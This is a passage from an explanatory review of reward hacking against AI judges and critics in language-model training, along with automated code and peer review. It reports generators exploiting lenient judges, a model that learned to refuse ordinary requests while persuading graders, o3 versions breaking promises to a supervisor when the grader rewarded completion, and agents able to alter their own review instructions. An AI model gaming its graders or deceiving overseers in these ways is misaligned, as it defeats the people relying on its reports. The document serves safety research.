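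### Which flaw a generator exploits first

A developer can test a critic before training and find that it accepts several kinds of bad answer. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) asked whether developers can predict which of these the generator will exploit. Their critics were language models that checked answers to maths problems against a reference answer. Some approved answers that made no attempt to solve the problem.

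Training can reinforce such an answer only if the generator produces it and the critic approves it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiplied the rate at which the generator produced each pattern by the critic's false acceptance rate for that pattern. This product is the pattern's exposure, which they expressed as the expected number of rewarded answers per training step of 256 answers.

In one run, the generator produced pattern A in 2.1% of its answers, and the critic approved 61% of those. It produced pattern B in 0.6% of its answers, and the critic approved 90% of those. The generator exploited pattern A first, which had an exposure of 3.3 rewarded answers per step, compared with 1.4 for pattern B. Testing the critic alone would have made pattern B look like the bigger danger.

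The generator, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, almost never gave contentless answers on its own. Only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers matched any of the 14 patterns. Lyu and colleagues therefore briefly fine-tuned it to produce the patterns before reinforcement learning. They varied how often each pattern appeared independently of how readily the critics accepted it, to separate the two factors.

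The next experiment consisted of 36 training runs with seven critics. A pattern counted as exploited when critic-approved wrong answers of that kind rose by at least 5 percentage points in two successive tests. This happened in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false acceptance rate in 6 of the 12 runs and was the one the generator produced most often in 2. In five runs, it led on neither measure.

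The false acceptance rate was more useful for predicting whether the generator would exploit a pattern at all. Given one exploited and one unexploited pattern from the main experiments, it ranked the exploited one higher 94% of the time, compared with 97% for exposure. Overall accuracy was much less informative. One critic was 98% accurate on ordinary answers, yet the generator exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. A related critic was 93% accurate but accepted contentless answers less often, and the generator exploited it in only one of three runs.

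Doubling exposure also roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began. Six further runs used only two patterns, which made up 3% to 4% of the fine-tuning examples. Predictions recorded before training were correct about which pattern would be exploited first in all six runs, and about the range of steps it would take.

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. It occurred in 12 of the 21 runs where the generator had learned the patterns and trained on hard problems, and in none of the 12 equivalent runs on easy ones. Early in training, the more vulnerable critics approved about a fifth of all answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of those to easy ones. An approved contentless answer therefore had an advantage about 2.6 times as large on hard problems. On easy problems, the critic also often approved ordinary answers as readily as contentless ones, so the generator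 had little to gain by switching. The two sets of problems came from partly different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

Exposure doesn't predict what happens after the first exploit. Once a pattern fills most of a group, its acceptance rate becomes the average that other patterns have to exceed. If the generator still produces a pattern that the critic accepts more often, that pattern can then take over. This happened in three of the six runs with two patterns.

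Fixing one flaw does not make a critic safe. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that the generator had exploited first, and the generator exploited another only 10 or 20 steps later than before. In two other runs, they blocked the pattern with the highest false acceptance rate, and the generator exploited the same pattern as it had originally.

These results come from one small generator, 300 training steps and patterns that the researchers chose in advance. No exploitation occurred in three comparison runs whose fine-tuning examples contained none of the patterns. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main experiments, but that threshold is unlikely to apply to every task. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, "let me verify" would have received about 15 approvals per 256-answer step at the start, yet it still faded. The model was quickly improving at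 arithmetic, so honest answers may soon have received as much reward as the flawed ones.

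## What happened when models were trained against one judge

Critic capture occurs when training fits the generator's outputs so closely to the critic that approval no longer tracks quality, and *J* falls towards zero. Egashira and colleagues designed their critic's errors, and Lyu and colleagues taught the generator which bad answers to try. Capture also happens without either intervention, when a generator trains against an ordinary language-model judge.

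### Fluent wrong answers in school maths

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used GRPO to train two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K maths problems for at least 150 steps. The judge received each problem and solution, but not the correct answer, and output "Yes" or "No" to whether the final answer was right. The reward rose with the judge's confidence in "Yes". Wang regularly tested the models on 200 problems kept out of training.

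The share of the smaller model's test answers accepted by a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge rose from 57% to 91%, while the smaller model's accuracy on the same problems fell from 33% to 25%. At the start, Wang set the threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of correct training answers. It also accepted 27% of wrong ones, so *J* was about 0.53. By steps 101 to 150, the judge accepted 86% of wrong answers, so *J* was at most 0.14.

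The wrong answers that passed were mostly ordinary, confident solutions. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The 1.5B model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41, and a 7B judge accepted the answer.

A poor training recipe could also explain why accuracy didn't improve, so Wang repeated the training using the correct answers, instead of the judge, to determine the reward. The 1.5B model gained 5.4 percentage points on a larger set of 500 test problems. The 0.5B model gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so that model's earlier failure to improve can't be attributed to the judge. The judge probably did cause the 0.5B model's decline, since the model finished at 32%, almost where it started, when trained with correct rewards.

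Even accurate labels on the training answers would have been misleading. In 11 of Wang's 12 pairings of model and judge, accuracy on training problems rose at first. The 0.5B model's accuracy went from about 22% to peaks between 29% and 47%. Models sample their answers with some randomness during training, and the samples were mostly just moving closer to the answer that was already most likely. After 50 steps with the 3B judge, the 0.5B model's sampled answers to test problems were 13 points more accurate, but its most likely answers were only 0.4 points more accurate. The same thing happened early in training with correct rewards.

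### Better judges, shallower capture

The table shows Wang's results for the 0.5B model, whose test accuracy was 33% before training. AUC, also measured before training, is the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

| Judge | AUC | Test answers accepted, before and after | Wrong training answers accepted, before and late in training | Test accuracy at step 150 |
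|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 16% → 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 27% → 86% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 28% → 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.83 | 59% → 94% | 27% → 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 60% → 91% | 45% → 91% | 11% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 43% → 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 45% → 99% | 9% |

Judges with a higher AUC generally ended up accepting fewer wrong answers. Across all 12 pairings, the rank correlation between AUC and the depth of capture was −0.69. Within each model family, the larger judge ended up accepting fewer wrong answers, but size did not predict this well across families. The three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up accepting 47%, 76% and 89% of wrong answers.

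One comparison by Wang suggests that a judge's own quality matters more than its lead over the generator, contrary to what some researchers expect. It set a 3B judge overseeing the 0.5B model against a 7B judge overseeing the 1.5B model. The 3B judge had the larger lead, but its false acceptance rate took only about 26 steps to rise halfway from its starting value to 100%, compared with about 90 for the 7B judge. Twelve pairings are too few to separate the two explanations formally. Wang also tested only judges that gave one-word verdicts without reasoning first, and none was clearly weaker than its generator.

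### The exploitation rate

Unlike maths problems, most questions to a doctor don't have known answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions that each came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. A judge marked each criterion as met or not, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria marked as met.

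One set of runs used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge, and another used gpt-oss-120b as a strong one. Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared both judges with a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that gave no rewards during training. The weak judge agreed with the panel's majority verdict on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong judge agreed with it on 92% of both.

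To measure how much of the generator's apparent progress was false, Mahmoud and colleagues compared its answers every 25 training steps. They picked out the criteria that the judge credited now but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that all three panel models reject:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

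During training under the weak judge, a growing share of what the generator newly "learned" could not be found in its answers by any panel model. This share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Generators with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in medicine under the weak judge.

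The rate probably understates the problem because the panel has to be unanimous. But the rate could also rise for a less worrying reason. A judge whose verdicts are somewhat random will keep crediting new criteria after the generator has stopped improving, and most of those credits will be wrong. HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, gives better evidence of real damage. The model trained under the weak judge reached its best HealthBench score at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained under the strong judge was still improving at the end.

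Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits by cause. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In 35%, the judge inferred something the answer never stated. In the remaining 29%, the answer covered the right topic but not the specific point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the split among the three causes was nearly the same for both.

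### The self-internalization gap

Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a measure that needs no outside judge. It uses a language model's ability to calculate how probable any text is given a prompt.

They gave the generator the rubric along with the question and had it write ten answers. The generator then calculated how probable those answers were with the rubric in the prompt, and how probable they were without it. The self-internalization gap is the average difference per token:

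gap = log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with the rubric

The gap is normally negative, because the rubric makes answers that follow it more likely. For example, if the average log-probability per token is −1.0 with the rubric and −1.3 without it, the gap is −0.3. As the generator learns to meet the criteria without seeing them, the gap moves towards zero.

In each of the four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's scores, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap peaked partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the judge's reward kept rising until about the end. A team could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training. The gap can't show which criteria the judge is getting wrong, and because the rubric is its standard, it probably can't show that the rubric is missing something. Mahmoud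 and colleagues also ran each configuration only once.

### Judge error and rubric error

A judge makes an error when it gives credit for a criterion that the answer doesn't meet. A better judge can fix this, but even a judge that applies every criterion correctly may score a worse answer higher if the rubric leaves out something important.

Mahmoud and colleagues found rubric errors in the medical run with the strong judge. They had the panel compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric.

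On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The answers became much longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones.

The rubrics rewarded the generator for writing this way. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, and only 8.6% to avoiding faults or checking that statements were true. A rubric writer can fairly easily list what a good answer should mention, but not every way an answer might mislead. The emoji-filled revisions in Zhang's replication of Constitutional AI had a similar cause, since they broke none of the written principles.

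The strong judge still limited the decline in overall quality, which fell by 0.95 points in the medical run, compared with 2.26 under the weak judge, and by 0.31 in the science run, compared with 1.65. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest giving more weight to faults or updating the rubric during training, but they didn't test either. Their evidence that the rubric's balance caused the decline is only correlational.

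### When training fools the reference check too

These measurements are only as good as the reference check. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the reference check also failed.

Liu and colleagues used a design similar to that of Gao and colleagues. The gold standard was a large model, gpt-oss-120b, which scored answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They used its scores to train smaller Qwen3 models as judges. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first, having been trained on the gold-standard model's written reasoning as well as its scores. They then used each judge to train generators for up to 1,200 steps.

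Generators trained against the judges without reasoning followed the familiar pattern in which the training judge's scores rose almost to the maximum, while the gold-standard scores rose and then fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. With the reasoning judges, both sets of scores kept rising, which looked like a success.

Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and found that it had stopped answering ordinary requests. In every output, it declined and added text designed to persuade a judge that declining was correct. The gold-standard model still gave these outputs high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the trick.

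The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that used GPT-4.1 as its judge, the Llama model scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%. The generators that started from Qwen models did not do as well.

Ordinary tests of the judges would not have predicted these results. On a fixed set of answers, a 14B judge without reasoning agreed with the gold standard slightly more than a 4B reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9 out of 100). Yet generators trained against the 14B judge got undeserved high scores only from that judge, while the Llama model trained against the 4B judge also got them from the gold standard.

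The 4B judge may have copied the gold standard's weaknesses along with its reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without showing them that reasoning, the resulting generators again fooled only the training judge. But copying can't be the whole explanation, because the same trick also fooled GPT-4.1.

Wang also found that answers that had fooled the 1.5B Qwen judge rarely fooled a 3B Llama model, but some that had fooled the 3B and 7B Qwen judges did fool it. Training against a better judge may therefore produce mistakes that are harder for other judges to catch.

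A high score from a second language model is thus weak evidence against capture, especially if the critic learned from that model. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their panel might share weaknesses with the judges it was checking. A reference check should include something other than a language model, such as known answers, a program, or people reading a sample of the outputs. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, reading the outputs was enough to expose the problem.

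### Training runs in which a judge helped

Training against a single language-model judge doesn't always end in capture. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used a task whose true reward a program can calculate exactly. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why an access-control system had allowed or blocked an action. The system based each decision on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved, so a program could work out which of them had affected the decision. The true reward was highest for an explanation that cited all the features that had affected the decision and no others.

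Before this training, the model's average true reward was 0.731. Training on the exact reward raised it to 0.871, averaged over two runs. Training with Claude Haiku as the judge raised it to 0.865, which is nearly the same. But this was a single run, and the judge only identified which features each explanation cited. A program did the rest of the scoring.

Training against two lenient scoring rules, neither of which used a language model, gave much worse results. One rule gave credit if the cited features were enough to determine the decision. An explanation could satisfy it by citing nearly every feature, and late in training one cited eight when only three mattered. The rule's score reached 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667. The other rule gave credit for citing the real reasons and deducted nothing for extra ones. Its score reached 0.974 while the true reward fell to 0.692.

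Random errors in the critic also lowered the true reward. When Arunkumar and colleagues had the critic misread each feature 15% of the time, which affected about 80% of explanations, the true reward fell to 0.678 in one run and 0.648 in another. But the noisy critic's scores were even lower, so these runs would not have looked successful.

Arunkumar and colleagues also audited the critics without using the model being trained. They wrote explanations of known quality and measured how often each critic preferred the worse of two explanations. The first lenient rule did so 21% of the time and the second 13%, and both tended to score explanations too highly. In a similar test on the training tasks, the judge preferred the worse explanation 9% of the time and tended to score slightly too low. The audit gave some warning of which critics the model would exploit.

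It was less useful for predicting the amount of harm. In the original experiment, training on the first lenient rule lowered true reward by 0.218 compared with training on the exact reward. In ten further runs that varied the software, model and training settings, the drop was between 0.017 and 0.096. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference, but none accounted for it.

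*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which training a model against a learned judge worked better than training it against correct answers. The judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, checked each solution step by step in writing before giving a verdict. Its training data came from a larger model, which checked each solution 16 times without being given the right answer. The majority of those checks decided whether each step was labeled correct.

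Rahman and colleagues then used this judge to train a 7B maths model. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 34.5% to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for a model rewarded for matching the correct final answer. Random rewards produced no improvement, so the Qwen model wasn't improving regardless of the reward. Some of the lead over the model rewarded for correct answers may be luck, since on two of the benchmarks it is only one problem.

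The result also depended on strict formatting rules, which allowed one final answer and nothing after it. Without them, the model learned to end its answer with a different problem that was already solved. The judge graded the added problem and gave full marks. Training reward reached its maximum while test accuracy fell almost to zero.

Rewarding individual steps created further loopholes. When the reward included the share of correct steps, the model split simple operations into many tiny steps. Under another reward formula, it put the whole solution into one step.

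### When the reward comes from the generator

Kimi K2's critic changed along with the generator, but it learned from tasks with checkable results. Other methods lack this outside evidence and take the reward entirely from the generator.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested several of these methods on maths problems. In the simplest, the generator answers each question several times, and any answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. The critic is therefore the generator's own majority vote, which changes with every update.

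Training a small Qwen3 model on a self-generated reward at first worked as well as training it on correct answers. The reward then kept rising while the reward's accuracy and the model's results on three competition benchmarks fell. He et al. tried five kinds of self-generated reward and many training settings, and nearly all of them eventually made the model worse. Even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps.

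The mathematics shows why. Suppose a share *p* of the generator's answers match the majority, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. If an update went as far as the reward and penalty favour, the new share would be:

new share = *p*·e^(1/β) / (*p*·e^(1/β) + 1 − *p*)

In theory, each update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time and the correct answer 30% of the time, and each update doubles the odds of the majority answer. After three updates, the model gives the wrong answer 84% of the time and the correct answer 8% of the time. Real updates shift the odds in the same direction, but by less. The reward rises because the answers agree more often, whether or not they are right.

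Self-generated rewards mostly strengthen what the model already tends to do. He et al. trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using its own confidence as the reward. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in its original answer, whether or not that answer was right. Rahman et al. used majority voting as the reward, and after 150 steps their model collapsed into giving identical wrong answers.

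The model avoided the collapse when the training set was small. It stayed stable for 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems but failed with 512 or more. He et al. think that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without otherwise changing much. More surprisingly, accuracy on other problems improved even when the majority answer was wrong for nearly all of the 32 training problems. This improvement can't have come from the answers themselves, and it resembles the gains that some Qwen models make from random rewards.

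A model can do better as its own critic when checking is much easier than solving. In the Countdown game, players combine given numbers to reach a target, so checking a solution takes only simple arithmetic. He et al. had models solve these puzzles and judge their own solutions. Around step 200, the judgments became less accurate as the generator started to exploit them, then partly recovered, but true performance rose throughout. A model that had already learned to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to over 80%. The version without that training succeeded with only one of two checking prompts.

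The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) warns of the same risk in larger systems where models also write their own training tasks. The generator, critic and tasks may all adapt to one another while performance on independent tests stagnates or falls.

### Models that follow the grader

So far, each generator has learned a particular trick, such as padding an explanation. A model might instead learn a general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. When the grader rewards what the developers want, this model looks the same as one trying to do what they want.

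Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained both on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing the task regardless of the consequences, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents never described how AI models behave, so neither copy could imitate an example.

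In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish the task. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader would reward than the early version's did. A second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify a report, had similar results.

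Højmark and colleagues also used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Their documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. On average across 14 coding tests, the model followed the grader more as training went on. When the conflict was between two of the other authorities, the results changed much less. The trend was clear on some tests but weak or mixed on others, possibly because the models didn't always recall the documents.

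Højmark and colleagues found that several other explanations, including that later versions had absorbed the documents better, did not account for the trend. They also checked the method on three models that they had trained to please a known authority. It identified the right authority in most tests, but often failed for the model trained to please users. The o3 results come from unreleased versions, so they don't show how often the finished product behaves this way.

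Developers can fix a specific loophole by changing the critic, but a model that follows its grader may adapt to the new critic too. Learning to exploit one kind of critic also seems to make models more likely to follow their grader. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Reversing the documents about the grader changed how often the model used a particular coding style by an average of 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, the change was only 2 points in the original and 15 in a version that had learned to cheat.

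## Automated review of code and research

During training, a generator gets thousands of chances to learn what its critic will accept. An author whose code or paper a model reviews gets far fewer, but the model's decision takes effect immediately. Approved code goes to users, and people spend time and computing power on approved research ideas.

Model reviewers are already common in software. According to GitHub figures cited in Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* (2026), GitHub's Copilot reviewer had completed more than 60 million reviews, a tenfold increase in under a year, and an agent took part in more than one in five reviews on the site.

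### The Claude Code team's process

Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On 15 October 2026, Osmani, Lunt and Wang described how the team reviews these changes in *How the Claude Code team does code review*. The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, and with no rise in incidents or reverts (merged changes that someone has to undo). Each change passes through these layers:

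| Layer | What happens | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Before submission | Claude runs the tests and builds the program, then a second agent reads the change without the first agent's context | Programs and Claude |
| Automatic checks | Tests run on several platforms, and any failure blocks the merge | Programs |
| Code review | Several agents look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on each finding | Claude |
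| Security review | A separate review looks for security problems | Claude |
| Approval | A classifier rates the risk and requires approval from no one, one person or two people | The classifier, then people |
| Merge queue | The automatic checks run again on the latest version of the code | Programs |
| Staged release | Anthropic's employees use the change first, then some users, then the rest | Anyone who notices a problem |
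| Recovery | Engineers switch off the new feature, fix it or revert the change | People |

Unresolved findings from either review block the merge. The vote on each finding is meant to remove false alarms, but it may also throw out a real bug, and it can't add one that no agent reported. If the searching agents find 70% of bugs and the voters keep 90% of the real findings, the review catches 63% of bugs. Authors waste less time on false alarms, but the false acceptance rate goes up slightly.

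The reviewer has also needed correcting. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a reviewer that spent most of its effort on existing code, and a change that went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), by a developer who writes as paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

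A limit on rounds also makes an accidental approval less likely. Suppose no attempted fix removes a bug, and the reviewer has a 20% chance of overlooking it each time. The reviewer would approve the code within three rounds 49% of the time, and within ten rounds 89%.

### What the revert rate measures

Between June and September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. This is good evidence that the whole process coped with the extra volume, but not that fewer bad changes got through. If merges had exactly doubled and the reverted share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes than before.

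The figures are much weaker evidence about the reviewer, because a better generator would also lower the revert rate. Suppose the team reverts a fixed fraction of the faulty changes it merges. If the share of faulty drafts falls from 10% to 6%, the revert rate falls by 40% even if the reviewer approves everything. With the share still at 10%, a reviewer that approves all sound changes would have to lower its false acceptance rate from 50% to about 29% to achieve the same reduction.

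Other things could have lowered the revert rate, such as smaller changes or better tests. Engineers can also switch off a faulty feature without reverting the code. People also had less time to find problems in the changes merged in September, which matters unless the team counted reverts over a fixed period after each merge.

When Anthropic launched its review product, it reported in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that the share of its code changes receiving substantive review comments had risen from 16% to 54%. That figure doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

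### Claude reviewing Claude

paddo objects that all the model reviewers in this process are Claude. If Claude has a blind spot, the agents that search for bugs and the agents that vote on them may share it, so extra votes add less than they seem to.

For some of the evidence, the developer asked models to redo real changes to a product, then ran the tests from the original fix. One of Anthropic's Opus models failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. On another change, no model from any company passed. These results suggest that a model repeats its mistakes when it writes code, which is not quite the same as missing them in review.

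The developer's review logs give more direct evidence. After Claude reviews a change, a second model (Codex, Grok or Gemini) reviews it too, and Claude checks the second model's findings. The logs record 51 such reviews between 20 September and 27 October 2026. In 45 of them, the second model found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

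paddo calls the numbers rough. The Claude reviews ran at medium effort. Some code changed between the two reviews, so a few of the bugs were new rather than missed. One large change accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews that found a serious bug. A small model extracted the counts from the reports, and the developer only spot-checked them.

The 29 reviews also covered fewer than 29 separate changes, and the 44 serious bugs they found were in only about ten. The logs include no comparison with a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs, especially at higher effort. Claude also decided which findings were real, so it would have counted a real bug as a false alarm if it couldn't recognise the bug even after another model pointed it out.

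The logs are still worrying for anyone who relies on a single Claude review, because Claude itself confirmed that the missed bugs were real. We can't use them to estimate how many bugs would get through the Claude Code team's process, which uses several agents with other layers around them.

### Bugs that the other layers might catch

The logs include four examples of flaws Claude missed. One program counted a refund twice after a payment timed out. Another accepted commands from any web page. A third let one user read another's files through a specially written file path, and a fourth could be deployed with out-of-date passwords and keys.

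Tests could catch some of these without relying on a model's opinion of the code. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends property tests. An engineer or agent writes a rule that should always hold, such as "an account balance never goes below zero", and a program generates thousands of inputs to try to break it. A rule that refunds never exceed the original payment might expose the double refund, if the inputs included a timeout.

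The inputs aren't shaped by the biases of the agent that wrote the code, but someone still has to think of the rule. If Claude writes both the code and the tests, it may leave the same case out of both. Osmani also recommends differential tests for rewrites, which run the old and new versions on the same inputs and count any unexpected difference as a fault. These tests need no rule, but they only work when an old version exists and behaved correctly.

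The Claude Code team always requires a person to approve changes to billing, the automatic updater and the files that control the automatic checks, and an agent's approval doesn't count. A person would therefore have to approve a change that introduced a refund bug. For changes elsewhere, such as one that introduced a file-reading bug, the need for human approval depends on the classifier's risk rating. If the classifier underrates the risk and the reviewers miss the bug, the change can merge without human approval.

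Rollback works best for failures that people notice. Anthropic's employees would probably notice a crash while testing the change. The file-reading bug could go unnoticed until someone exploited it, and reverting the code wouldn't make the exposed files private again. If the classifier labels a change with a bug like that low risk, preventing the harm may well depend on Claude's reviews.

### When a model's approval counts towards a merge

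Many teams have GitHub block a merge until a set number of reviewers approve it. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that Copilot's approval can count towards that number. In its documentation, GitHub compares this approval to a teammate's. The feature is in public preview and is off by default. Without it, Copilot only comments and gives an opinion on whether the change is ready. Administrators can limit the feature to certain files, and any new edit to the change cancels Copilot's approval.

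GitHub's August notice *Copilot code review* (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to changes written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. When a change requires approval, however, someone other than the person who asked Copilot for it must approve it.

Teams can give Copilot written instructions about what to check. GitHub has it read them from the proposed version of the code, so that developers can test new instructions before merging them. An agent that edits the instructions as part of its change therefore also alters the standard for its own review, which could weaken the review. A team could guard against this by not counting Copilot's approval of changes to the instruction files.

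Anthropic has also moved toward automated approval. When it launched its code reviewer, it said that approval was still a human decision. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a newer feature, in public beta, that lets Claude post an approval that GitHub can accept as the required one. The feature reads its policy from the main version of the code, so a change can't rewrite the rules that apply to it.

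The documentation warns that some settings let a change merge when only its author has looked at it. For example, a rule that lets Claude approve a change doesn't start a code review, so Claude can approve a change that hasn't been reviewed unless the team also requires the review to pass first. Wahi's judge similarly produced scores without judgment when the software filled in a middling score for every missing rating.

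Anthropic uses developers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions to tune its reviewer. Developers can react only to comments the reviewer makes, so a bug it misses gets no reaction. Tuning on these reactions alone would discourage annoying comments but do little to reduce the number of missed bugs.

### How many teams let agents review their own code

In a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders, 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that the same agents had written. LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, and 325 finished the questionnaire (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells an AI reviewer and so has an interest in showing that review is a problem.

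Most of these agents aren't the only reviewers. In the same survey, 82% said that developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But the quality of that review varies, with 58% saying they understood the intent of AI-generated changes but not every detail, and 11% saying they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. In addition, 74% said a person always or usually verified what an AI reviewer flagged, which catches false alarms but not bugs the AI missed.

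Only 22% of respondents said their organisations tracked defects that reached users, and 24% said they tracked no review measures. Many teams would therefore lack a warning sign like the Claude Code team's revert rate.

Human review can also disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. Osmani cites data from Faros AI, another company that sells to software teams, on 22,000 developers. As teams went from low to high use of AI, the number of changes merged with no review rose by 31%.

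### AI reviews at a scientific conference

Scientific conferences have the same shortage of reviewers. AAAI, a large conference on artificial intelligence, received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the conference gave an AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review. The reviews took less than a day to produce and cost under $1 per paper.

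The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for earlier work. It then wrote a review, checked it for unsupported claims and inconsistencies with the paper, and revised it. Another model checked the final version, and people investigated the problems it flagged.

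Senior researchers, not this critic, made the decisions at AAAI. The critic's reviews were clearly labelled and contained no scores or recommendations, and each paper also had at least two human reviews at that stage.

Biswas and colleagues surveyed authors and reviewers and received 5,834 responses, each about a single review. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. Among the conference's reviewers and senior committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it missed points a person would probably have caught.

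The responses were voluntary, and they were opinions of the reviews, not checks of their accuracy. An author may appreciate a detailed review that misses the paper's main flaw. The researchers therefore also planted errors in published papers, and their system caught substantially more of them than a simple AI review did.

At AAAI, only 14% of the reviewers and committee members said the AI review had changed their view of the paper, so these reviews probably had a modest effect on decisions. Models have more influence in systems that do research on their own. Biswas and colleagues note that these systems write, criticise and revise a paper in a loop, as in Self-Refine, without needing a human reviewer.

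### Judging ideas before anyone tests them

A critic can also assess a research proposal before anyone does the work. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compares models' verdicts with those of experts who read only the proposals. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, approved all of the proposals that the experts considered sound and 94.6% of those they considered unsound. Its *J* was therefore about 0.05, very close to the 0 that a critic would get by approving everything.

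With a harsher prompt, the model approved 74.4% of the sound proposals but still approved 44.4% of the unsound ones, for a *J* of 0.30. The new prompt made the model both stricter and better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, changing the examples in the judge's prompt mostly made the judge more lenient.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested newer models on a harder task, judging which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. A Claude model wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set of proposals independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

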